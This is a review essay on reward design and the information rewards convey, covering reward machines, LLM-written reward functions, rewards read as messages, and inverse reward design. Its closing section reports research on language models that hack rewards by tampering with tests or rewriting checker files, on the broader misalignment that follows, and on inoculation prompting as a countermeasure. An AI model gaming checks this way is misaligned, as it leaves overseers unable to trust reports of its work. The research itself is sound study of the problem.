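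Surprisingly, the result is the same for any reward that varies between states, whether the reward is at a single goal or differs across all 100 states. If somebody chose the reward without knowing anything about the environment, all 200 bits must have come from the environment. This supports Hafner's emphasis on discovery, because a goal alone doesn't contain the knowledge needed to reach it.

Designers usually know something about the environment, however, so the reward can supply part of the 200 bits. An expert-matching reward contains the whole policy, although it lies outside the theorem, which covers only rewards for states. Milestones supply much less. Suppose the designer knows the 100-state environment perfectly and marks five states as milestones. There are about 75 million ways to choose five states out of 100, so the choice can convey at most 26 bits. The agent must still learn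 at least 174 of the 200 bits.

This formula doesn't suit Minecraft because it treats every state as unrelated to every other, whereas an agent that has learned to cut down one tree can cut down most others. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the complete state, has no memory, always takes the same action in the same state, and has found the best policy. None of these four assumptions holds for Dreamer, which has a memory, sees only what is in front of it and seldom finds a diamond. They list all four as subjects for future work. They do show that the prior needn't be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged.

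### Informative for which learner?

Researchers who design rewards often call them "informative" without having bits in mind. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis, an informative reward is one that speeds up learning effectively. Devidze says a designed reward should also keep the original best policies and be understandable to people. A single reward for completing the task does both but is not informative. Handwritten rewards for subgoals are informative and easy to understand but may change the best policy. Potential-based rewards keep the best policy and can be informative, but they are hard to understand because they assign a number to every situation.

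Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the same reward can be informative for one learner and useless for another. In their method, a teacher who knows a good policy keeps changing the reward to suit the learner's current one. Ideally, the teacher would choose the reward that leaves the learner with the best policy after its next update. Since trying out every reward would be slow, they derive a shortcut. In its simplest form, the informativeness of a reward function R is the average of

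w(s, a) × [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] × [R(s, a) − R̄(s)].

Here A(s, a) is how good the action is by the teacher's standards, Ā(s) is the average for the actions the learner now takes, and R̄(s) is the average reward those actions would earn. The weight w is large for situations that both the learner and the teacher's policy often reach, and for actions the learner often takes. A reward scores highly if it favours better actions in situations where the learner is likely to try them.

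A fixed list of milestones can work like a curriculum because the reward that informs the agent changes as it learns. In the lock, a beginner reaches the twelfth stage once in 10¹¹ attempts, so a reward there has almost no weight, while a reward at the first stage is informative right away. Once the agent always presses the correct first button, that reward equals the average reward at the stage, the last bracket becomes zero, and the second stage's reward becomes the informative one. The terminal reward becomes informative only after the agent has mastered the other eleven stages.

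For a very simple case, Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner finds the best policy in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions, however many states there are. The proof assumes a finite environment, a teacher who knows a best policy and can set the reward for every action in every state, and a learner who always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under those conditions, the teacher is using the rewards to tell the learner the best action in each state. A world with 100 states and four actions would then take a handful of rounds, and the rewards would specify all 200 bits of the policy, two for each state.

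Their experiments used more restricted rewards. In one, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, and the teacher could set rewards only for whole blocks of nine squares and for the goal. In the other, the agent had to fetch a key before going to a goal. In both tasks, agents learned faster with the changing rewards than with the original reward or a fixed designed reward. The advantage was greater when the learners started with different bad habits. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that both environments are simple and that changing rewards can make learning unstable.

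Learning can be fast for two different reasons. The lock's milestones let the agent test its guesses, while in the theorem of Devidze and colleagues the teacher has put the solution into the reward.

### How much a designer would have to say to be safe

All these counts concern rewards that help an agent reach a goal. Rewards that also keep the agent from doing anything people would find unacceptable along the way could require far more information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy derive a lower limit on how much information this requires in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

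They call objectives that evaluate outcomes *consequentialist* and objectives that evaluate the actions themselves, such as training a program to imitate people's actions, *deontological*. Somebody could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing a cure, but a very capable agent may find an extreme method that the designer never considered. By this definition, Dreamer's milestones reward outcomes, because having a furnace earns a point however the agent got it. The milestones leave fewer surprises than a reward for the diamond alone, since the designer has at least thought about the stages.

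In their model, the designer has a complete set of preferences over outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of events. The designer can pass on only an approximation of these preferences, which the agent then maximises with full knowledge of the environment. The limit on the information the designer must provide is a factor that grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to cover about 1/p alternatives rather than a single safe outcome.

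Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that the agent can reach one outcome in a million, and that the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time. In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, the first factor is then 8.5 bits and the second is a million, so the designer has to supply at least 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte. That is roughly 100,000 times as much as Dreamer's list of items, but it fits in an ordinary computer file. Marklund and colleagues think the real amount would be too large to supply. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. These figures are only illustrations, so the theorem shows how the required information grows but not how large it is in practice.

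The result also depends on three strong assumptions. The designer settles the objective in advance and can't correct it later. An outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. And the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from knowing that one is safe, which seems unrealistic, because people who object to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by grouping similar outcomes. They argue that the second factor may stay just as large, since the outcomes in a group may all be out of reach.

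For milestones, the most important assumption is that the designer's objective reflects only preferences and no knowledge of the environment. In the example with one safe outcome in a thousand, a designer who knew what the agent could reach would name a safe outcome within its reach, which takes about 10 bits instead of 8.5 million. The people who chose the items for the Minecraft competitions knew that a player can make an iron pickaxe in every ordinary world, so they needed no contingency plans. Designers of an agent that acts in the real world know much less about what it will be able to do.

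How much a designer has to specify also depends on how capable the agent is. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can lead to better results than acting at random, as long as something keeps the agent from pursuing it too hard. In practice, developers do this by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to an earlier one. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent ask people, as it works, about outcomes it is unsure of, so that the designer wouldn't have to supply all the information at the start.

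## Written instructions turned into reward functions

Several systems now turn English instructions into reward functions. These systems are the strongest evidence for 827a's view that rewarding the steps of a task amounts to telling the agent how to do it, because their rewards start out as instructions.

### A reward that reads as a list of steps

The plainest case is the *reward machine*, the type of reward function that Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed so that agents could see its structure. It is a small automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of stages and moves to another when a certain event occurs. Each move has a reward attached. A separate piece of code, the *labelling function*, checks after every action which of the relevant events have just happened. For the instruction "get wood, then make a table, then make a pickaxe", the machine looks like this:

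| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets wood | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The agent makes a table | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | The agent makes a pickaxe | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and brings no reward. The second column lists the instruction's steps in order, so someone who had never seen the original sentence could recover it from the table.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested reward machines in a simplified Minecraft-like world, on ten tasks that earlier researchers had written as lists of steps. To get a gem, for example, the agent must get wood, use a workbench, get iron, use a toolshed and use an axe. Toro Icarte's team removed the order wherever it was unnecessary, so the agent could get the iron at any time before using the toolshed. Reward machines can also include loops and conditions. For example, one can reward the agent for delivering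 coffee only if it hasn't broken any decorations on the way.

Toro Icarte and colleagues then compared agents that learned from the same reward machines. One was an ordinary Q-learning agent that knew which stage it was in, and another could also consult the machine itself. After every action, the second agent worked out what reward and next stage the action would have led to in each of the other stages, and learned from all of these cases. If it wandered into the office without any coffee, it still learned something about how to deliver coffee later. It did much better than the first agent, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless" in the Minecraft-like world. Since the reward function was the same, the advantage came from seeing the steps listed in the machine. An agent that receives only the reward numbers may therefore learn very little from those steps.

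*ARM-FM* separates the rewards from the instructions more directly. A language model writes the reward machine and adds a sentence for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key", which the agent receives in numerical form. The researchers trained one agent on up to ten small tasks at once. With the sentences but no staged rewards, its performance fell quickly as they added tasks, because it had only a weak signal to learn from. With the rewards but no sentences, it could learn several tasks but struggled because it didn't know which subgoal was active. It did well on all ten tasks when it had both.

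The trained agent also solved a new task, made up of familiar subgoals, without further training. Rewards for the new task can't explain this, because the agent didn't learn from any. The sentences served as instructions that directed its behaviour from the first step, which rewards can't do.

A reward machine also needs a labelling function, because the word "wood" has no effect until some code recognises wood. In *ARM-FM*, the language model writes this code too. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that can interpret images to judge which events have happened. This model sometimes makes mistakes, so the system assigns a probability to each stage instead of settling on one. If the agent has to unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report of an open drawer doesn't count as finishing the task. The system gets such constraints from a written description of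 the environment, so it needs more human knowledge than the instruction contains.

### From sentences to reward code

Before language models could write usable code, researchers trained networks to turn sentences into rewards. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They paid online workers to describe three-second clips of people playing, and used 6,870 of these descriptions to train a network to judge whether a sentence fits a series of actions. An agent then played with an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and at each step the network estimated how well the agent's actions so far fitted the instruction. The reward added from this estimate speeds up learning, and because the estimate is used as a potential, the added reward doesn't change which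 policies are best.

Across 15 tasks, agents with an instruction completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents that were rewarded only at the goal. (The paper calls this a 60% improvement, but these figures make it 69%.)

The reward left out much of the sentence's meaning, though, because the network received only the proportion of steps on which the agent had taken each action. It therefore couldn't take the skull into account or distinguish "jump, then go down" from "go down, then jump". With a simple sentence like "climb down the ladder", the reward tended to rise with downward moves and fall with all other actions, which is close to specifying the right button. The network did worse with sentences containing the word "jump". In one task, whose descriptions included "Jump once then down", the agent learned more slowly than it did without any instruction.

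In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as code. Given a short task description and the source code of a robot simulator, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained agents with them, and GPT-4 revised the functions using the results, including statistics from the training. After five rounds, the rewards worked at least as well as those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks.

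Most of GPT-4's rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, especially on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated and still worked much better than the experts' rewards. The same task description can therefore lead to very different reward functions, so much of what they contain can't have come from the description. Some of it came from the human-written measure of success that the system used to compare candidates.

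### From instruction to video review

A measure of success doesn't show how the robot succeeded. If the score depends only on where a package ends up, a robot can do equally well by throwing it or by pushing it gently. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a review of videos. Their system, published in June 2026, works as follows:

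1. GPT-5 receives the instruction and a description of the simulator in code, and divides the task into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of parts based on the subtasks, plus a large bonus for success.
3. A computer trains a simulated robot on each reward function and records what it does.
4. GPT-5 looks at the images and the reward values, scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done, and describes what went wrong.
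5. The system keeps the reward function with the best average score. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if necessary and revises the code, and the next round begins.

Lee and colleagues ran five rounds for each task and evaluated the results in two ways. They measured success with the test that came with each task, such as whether the robot had plugged in a charger. To measure instruction-following, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos of the robots on a five-point scale, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for 12 tabletop tasks were:

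| Reward function | Success | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, for success only | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dense, written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Written by Ma and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Written by Lee and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The largest gain came from adding intermediate rewards of any kind. On these short tasks, reviewing videos made only a small difference.

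The difference was larger on four tasks for a humanoid robot. The new method scored 0.70 for instruction-following, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. But its success rate, 0.42, was slightly lower than Eureka's. A reward can therefore improve how well a robot follows instructions without helping it reach the goal more often.

The comparison of instruction-following is somewhat biased towards the new method, because it chose its rewards by having a model judge images, and a model also graded the results in much the same way. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the grading to reduce this bias, but the ratings still don't come from people. They also added the parts of their method to Eureka one at a time, on two of the tasks. The video review raised instruction-following from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then mainly helped the robot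 finish the task, raising the success rate on the charger task from 0.83 to 1 but instruction-following only to 0.84.

### Delivering a package without using hands

In one of the humanoid tasks, the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. GPT-5 divided this into seven subtasks, the third being to place both hands firmly on the back of the package. After training on an early reward function, the robot crouched, leaned its upper body against the package and shoved it along. It earned rewards for getting behind the package and moving it towards the target, but its reward for hand contact stayed low. In the attempt that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, the package stopped just over 10 centimetres from the target, slightly too far to count as delivered. Other robots from early in the search reliably delivered the package by leaning,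 with an instruction-following score of about 0.30.

Although the reward came from an instruction and referred to hands, the robot could earn most of it without using them properly, because the reward function added its parts together. An instruction requires every step, but with a sum the robot can make up for a skipped step by doing well on the others.

GPT-5 fixed this by multiplying the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, instead of adding a reward for average contact. If one hand scored 0.6 and the other 0, the average was 0.3, so the original code still rewarded the robot for contact and could also reward it for moving the box. Under the revised code, the robot gets no reward for moving the box until the second hand is in place. By the end of the search, the instruction-following score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose robot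 threw the package.

Even the revised code doesn't quite require the robot to push with both hands. It measures contact by how close each hand is to a point on the back of the box, so a robot could hold its hands near that point and still push with its chest. Fixing one such gap leaves others open to specification gaming. The improvement also took a lot of computing. A full search for one humanoid task covered 40 reward functions and took 240 to 360 hours on graphics processors to get a robot to follow a one-sentence instruction moderately well.

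### When an early step pays too well

Rewards for early subtasks can also keep an agent from learning later ones. In a basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the rewards for catching discouraged the robot from exploring throws. They don't explain why, but a robot that earns rewards for holding the ball probably loses them when it lets go.

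Similarly, one robot picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there until time ran out. Its rewards for being close and well aligned had levelled off, so pushing the plug in would have earned little more until the robot succeeded, which it never did.

In the instruction "catch the ball, then throw it", the word "then" marks the end of the first step. A weighted sum has no equivalent, but a reward machine does, because after a catch it moves to the next stage, where catching no longer earns a reward. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest giving the robot an explicit record of its current subtask. Dreamer's milestones avoid this problem because each is rewarded only once.

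### Whose knowledge a machine-written reward contains

When a language model writes the reward, the designers can say that no human specified the steps. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) is a good test of this claim because Li, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write rewards for finding diamonds in Minecraft and published their prompts.

GPT-4 wrote the reward code, checked it for mistakes and analysed failed attempts. It labelled situations only as good or bad. Li and colleagues fixed the size of the reward or penalty at 1 for reaching the goal or for a serious failure such as death, and at 0.1 for anything in between.

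For an underground search, GPT-4 first rewarded the agent for moving, and the agent walked back and forth. GPT-4 then rewarded it for visiting new places instead. The agent also kept dying, and the records showed lava nearby, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down, where it couldn't see the lava, and stopped exploring properly. GPT-4 limited how far the agent could look up or down, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue the search.

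Li and colleagues deliberately left strategy out of the prompts, including any advice to avoid lava. But their prompt does mention that the agent starts at "the most common level to find diamonds", and it suggests exploring horizontally. An experienced player would give a beginner the same tips. The evidence for the lava penalty came from the agent's own deaths, but GPT-4 had to identify lava as the likely cause. The team didn't have to know that lava is dangerous, because GPT-4 had learned about lava from text that other people wrote.

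Training with the rewards also built on skills the agent already had. Before this training, it had learned to imitate 153 hours of play by another program, starting from a network that had learned from videos of people playing. With imitation alone, the agent got a diamond in 28.8% of attempts in forests, and training with GPT-4's rewards raised this to 36.5%. In the underground search, training with GPT-4's rewards raised the success rate from 38.9% to 45.2%, while training with a reward only for success reduced it to 0.5%.

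An agent whose rewards come from a language model may have had as much guidance as one whose rewards come from an engineer, because how much an agent can learn from a reward doesn't depend on who wrote it. If GPT-4 had compiled Dreamer's list of twelve items, Dreamer would have received the same numbers at the same moments, and it would still take about 75 bits to name the items.

When a model writes a reward function, it can be true that no engineer chose the steps it rewards, but the claim that it contains no human knowledge is much harder to defend if the model learned from human text. Some of the knowledge in such rewards is probably new, though. The tests that Ma and colleagues used came out around the time GPT-4's training data ended or later, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the experts' rewards. Where its rewards contradicted theirs and worked better, the improvement came partly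 from testing many candidates in the simulator, although people supplied both the simulator and the measure of success.

### From some rewards to all rewards

These systems show that a reward function can contain an instruction, but not that every reward function does, or even that every reward for intermediate steps does. Even if any list of steps can be translated into rewards, some rewards may not be translations of such a list.

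A reward machine contains instructions only if someone puts them there. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with a single stage can express any reward that depends only on the current situation, the action and its result. A reward for checkmate, for example, fits the same format as the list for making a pickaxe but contains no steps.

Dreamer's reward lies somewhere in between. Leaving aside the small reward for health, we can write it as a reward machine that tracks which of the twelve items have already earned a reward. This takes 2¹², or 4,096, stages, one for every possible combination, although the rules of Minecraft make most of them unreachable. Any missing item leads to a new stage, so this machine allows the items in any order, unlike the three-stage machine for the pickaxe, which allows only one. A reader could recover the names of the twelve items from this machine,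 but not a sequence of steps.

Dreamer wasn't even given the list of twelve items that earned rewards. It could work out its current stage from its record of the items it had carried, but that record didn't mark which ones were rewarded. In this respect, Dreamer was closer to Toro Icarte and colleagues' ordinary Q-learning agent than to their agent with access to the reward machine.

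## Rewards read as messages from a teacher

An agent that can't see the list of rewarded items could still suspect that somebody wrote one. It could ask why someone would reward it for getting a furnace, and guess that a furnace leads to something that person wants. People often treat rewards this way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of Alex, a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. Alex might treat the candy as an incentive and conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get more. Or he might treat it as a message from his parents that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

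The difference matters for 827a's charge because telling normally involves a speaker and a listener. A designer can write an instruction into a reward, as reward machines show. But if telling also requires a listener who takes the signal as a message, most reinforcement learning agents have never been told anything, no matter how much their designers wrote into the reward.

All the agents described so far maximise reward. Ho and colleagues compare them with a learner that treats feedback as evidence of the behaviour the teacher has in mind. It starts with every policy the teacher might want, and after each piece of feedback it updates their probabilities:

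P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(first feedback | policy) × P(second feedback | policy) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after the first is the probability that the teacher would have responded as she did if she were teaching that policy. A teacher will probably reward an action that matches the policy she is teaching and punish one that doesn't.

### A dog that profits from walking in circles

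Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to tell the two kinds of learner apart. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up two squares and then right two squares to a house at the top right. The four squares off this route are a garden, which the dog should keep out of.

Suppose the teacher gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. There are 2,592 policies that assign one move to each square outside the house. A learner that is looking for the teacher's policy and trusts the feedback completely can rule out half of them after one reward for stepping up. After rewards for all four steps, 72 remain. All 72 lead straight to the house and differ only in what the dog would do in the garden.

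A reward maximiser can earn more by walking in a loop. It goes up twice and right once, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. Four of these steps earn 1 point each and two lose 1 each, so each loop earns 2 points. In a ten-step day, a dog that walks one loop and then goes home earns 6 points, while a dog that goes straight home earns 4. This is the same fault that sent the bicycle round in circles. It doesn't affect a learner that reads rewards as messages, because a second reward for the same step adds no information about what the teacher wants.

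A teacher can avoid the problem by giving the dog a large reward for entering the house and punishing it for entering the garden or walking backwards. In simulations, incentives like these eventually worked with every type of learner, including those that read feedback as a message. Rewarding each correct step worked mainly with that last type. Incentives would therefore have been the safe choice for a teacher who didn't know what type of learner she had.

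In the first experiment, originally reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs take one step each. They responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six steps of the round trip added up to 1.20 on average, so on this scale a dog would gain by repeating the trip. Because a shock might hurt more than a treat pleases, the researchers also asked participants which sequences of punishments and rewards a dog would accept. Even by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would profit from. Sixteen tended to reward any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction.

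The participants might have behaved differently with a single dog they could watch improve, so 37 other people trained one dog for eight "days". Its moves followed a fixed script, and on the last day it walked the loop and earned an average of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, and the average fell to 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. People wean a successful learner off rewards, but slowly, and these participants were still clearly rewarding the correct steps along the path.

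The wording of the scale made little difference. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only words. In the first group, 36 people created profitable loops, as did 35 in the second.

In the hardest test, the dogs were programs that really learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six programs for ten days. Four of the programs maximised reward and two inferred the teacher's policy. People generally taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the policy consistently went on into the house. The other four went back for more rewards, and their teachers didn't respond by reducing the rewards for steps along the way. Programs that planned ahead with a model of the grid were harder to teach than programs that learned by habit, because they were better at finding these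 loops. The main result also held when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

These participants were online workers who trained cartoon characters for a few minutes. People with more practice might set better incentives, though most of the trained people in Booth and colleagues' experiment also judged each situation separately. That habit makes sense for a teacher commenting on a pupil's work, but it fails when the learner tries to accumulate as much reward as possible.

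People seem to expect others to take punishment as a message too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys the message without causing the offender any loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

A human teacher also considers what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing some green squares. In the last of three rounds, every dog avoided the green squares but took the same detour. In the first two rounds, some dogs had walked straight across the green, some had taken this detour, and some had taken the best route.

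On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had been bad before gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8. People whose dog had taken the detour all along gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. People therefore praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise, a pattern that no fixed reward for that step can reproduce.

MacGlashan and colleagues think that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action,

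A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s),

where q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and v(s) is the return to expect from the agent's current behaviour in that state. If the agent now earns 4 on average and an action would earn 6, the action has an advantage of 2. Once the agent has improved to an average of 7, the same action has an advantage of −1.

They built an algorithm on this idea called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many algorithms train a critic to estimate whether an action turned out better than usual. In COACH, a person makes that judgment by giving a number, which the algorithm uses directly to make the action more or less likely. One of the researchers used a game controller to train a wheeled robot with COACH, and taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An older algorithm called TAMER, which treats feedback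 as examples of a fixed reward function, learned three of the five. In one test, TAMER stopped a behaviour after being rewarded for it, because the reward was smaller than those it had learned to predict.

COACH doesn't suit every signal either. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated a grid with one reward at the goal and penalties for dangerous squares, where Q-learning did well and the simplest form of COACH did poorly. When they rewarded every correct action instead, COACH did well and Q-learning kept delaying the end of the episode to collect more reward. Each algorithm is designed for one interpretation of the numbers and learns badly when the sender intends another.

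Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already designed two algorithms that treat feedback as communication and interpret it according to the trainer's habits. Some trainers, for example, use silence as a signal.

Dreamer's reward function doesn't respond to the learner in this way. It gives +1 for the first log of an episode whether the agent has never found a tree before or has found thousands. Dreamer makes the comparison itself by checking whether its actions led to better returns than its critic predicted.

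### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent could read a reward function as a message even when the designer wrote it in advance and can't comment on each step. The paper assumes the designer had certain situations in mind and wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in them. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and stay unsure about others.

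Let w be the written reward, w* the reward that would express what the designer really wants, and M the environment she had in mind. The probability that she writes w is

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, by the standard of w*, of the behaviour that w produces in M. In words, she is more likely to write a reward the better it works, by her own standards, in the world she is thinking of. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a very high β she nearly always writes one that works as well as possible. The agent then reasons backwards from what she wrote to what she wants:

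P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w*, M) × P(w*).

The last factor is how plausible each candidate was before the agent saw the written reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. It later meets lava, which she never considered. To use invented numbers, suppose Alice's reward function subtracts 1 for each square of dirt, 3 for each square of grass, and nothing for lava. In the world she has in mind, one route crosses six squares of dirt and the other crosses four squares of grass. The robot would lose 6 points on the dirt route and 12 on the grass route, so it takes the dirt route.

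To keep the sums short, let β be 1, and let Alice choose between only two reward functions, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. The robot considers three equally plausible ideas of what she wants:

| What Alice may want | Value of the dirt route | Value of the grass route | Chance that she writes the "dirt" reward | Probability after the robot sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
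| Grass costs 3, lava costs nothing | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 100 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Grass costs 1, lava costs nothing | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

The written reward is good evidence about grass. If Alice minded grass no more than dirt, she would probably have sent the robot the shorter way. But the reward contains no evidence about lava, because the first two ideas lead to the same behaviour in a world without lava.

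The robot can now take a shortcut across two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across six squares of dirt. If it takes the written reward literally, the shortcut scores −2 and the detour −6, so it drives into the lava. If it reads the reward as evidence, the detour scores −6 under all three ideas, but the shortcut could score −102. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

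In their simulations, robots that reasoned like this avoided lava more reliably than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the designer's software had no category for lava, although the method worked less well if the software first sorted all terrain into the categories she knew. The same caution would keep a robot away from a pot of gold that the designer hadn't thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the robot ask her in such cases. The method also requires knowing which world she had in mind, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is a serious obstacle in environments as large as Minecraft.

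In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in the designer's world under the written reward, then reasons as though the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. It therefore treats the reward as an example of good behaviour in a familiar environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats each reward as independent evidence of the same wishes, so she doesn't need to find one reward that works in every environment.

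Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalize this idea as reward-rational choice. A person who writes a reward, demonstrates a task, compares two results or switches a robot off is choosing from a set of options. If she tends to choose options that serve her wishes, the robot can infer those wishes from any of these choices, using the same kind of formula. The best learner in Sumers and colleagues' mushroom task similarly reasoned about why the speaker had chosen a message.

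### Expressing an instruction and receiving one

Dreamer does not make this kind of inference. It predicts rewards, but no part of the program represents a designer, or a difference between the reward it received and the one somebody intended. Dreamer learns the +1 for a furnace as a regularity of the game, just as it learns that wood comes from trees.

An agent that did look for a designer's purpose in the twelve rewards would find at least two. All the items might matter equally, or only the diamond might matter, with the others leading to it. Ordinary play serves both purposes fairly well, so the rewards alone give the agent little basis for choosing between them. But an agent that kept the second purpose in mind would have a reason to choose the bold policy, which risks an early death for a diamond, over the careful one, which Dreamer's reward favours.

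We should therefore separate *expressing* an instruction from *receiving* one. A farmer puts an electric fence round a field to keep everybody out. A walker who sees the wire understands this and stays out without touching it. A cow touches the wire, gets a shock and learns to stay away. The farmer expressed the same wish to both, but only the walker received it as a wish. Dreamer is in the cow's position, and would be even if its reward function were a complete walkthrough of Minecraft.

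This makes "teaching" a less apt word in 827a's complaint, but it doesn't make Dreamer any more independent. The farmer's fence keeps the cow out of the field whether or not the cow understands fences. Similarly, Dreamer benefited from human knowledge of which stages were worth reaching, or at least from rewards that depended on that knowledge, without any notion that somebody had chosen them.

### If only the effect on behaviour counts

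827a could answer that designers can tell a program what to do without the program understanding them. If they arrange rewards so that it makes furnaces, and it then does, they have told it to make furnaces in the only sense that matters for a machine. People readily say that they told a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees.

This answer is hard to fault in simple cases. Ho and colleagues point out that when a learner only has to choose one action, such as which lever to press, a reward maximiser and a message reader behave identically, so observing their behaviour can't distinguish them.

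But in longer tasks the two behave differently. One dog goes home and the other goes round the garden on the same feedback, and one robot goes into the lava while another with the same reward function goes round it. Someone who cares only about effects still has to know how the learner interprets the signal, because the effect depends on it.

The difference also appears when the feedback stops. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) discuss a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares to get praise, she has no reason to share once he leaves the room, but she still has one if she took the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile. As evidence that people can learn in the second way, they cite a study of children who received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, these children still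 ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. That fits the theory, though the rewarded children may simply have got used to the taste by eating more of the vegetable.

If Dreamer's designers removed the rewards and also stopped training, its policy would stay the same and it would go on making furnaces. If they removed the rewards but kept training it, the estimated value of a furnace would sink towards zero, and training would eventually no longer favour making one. So the objection has some force for a finished agent, whose behaviour no longer depends on how it treats a reward, but much less for an agent that is still learning.

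### When words come with the reward

Unlike Dreamer, a language model has text to explain its rewards, because it reads a written prompt before it produces the answer that earns a reward. In programming tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes tests. A model may pass them without solving the problem, for instance by tampering with them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which is another name for specification gaming.

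MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns from such rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat in the company's programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. When the researchers added a statement to the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their behaviour elsewhere worsened much less. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the difference came from the wording of the prompts.

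This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had tested it a month earlier on models that learned from examples instead of rewards. When the training prompts asked for code that only had to pass the tests, the models learned to program but were less likely to cheat when later given an ordinary prompt. Irrelevant additions to the prompts had a much smaller effect. Wichers and colleagues explain that a model that already cheats on request doesn't have to change to match the examples, so training puts little pressure on it to cheat in general.

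*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result with rewards. Its models had to combine given numbers into a formula, but they could also rewrite the file that checked it. Two models trained with an extra line in their prompts exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the line after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as breaking the link between the faulty part of a reward and the prompts a model will receive in use.

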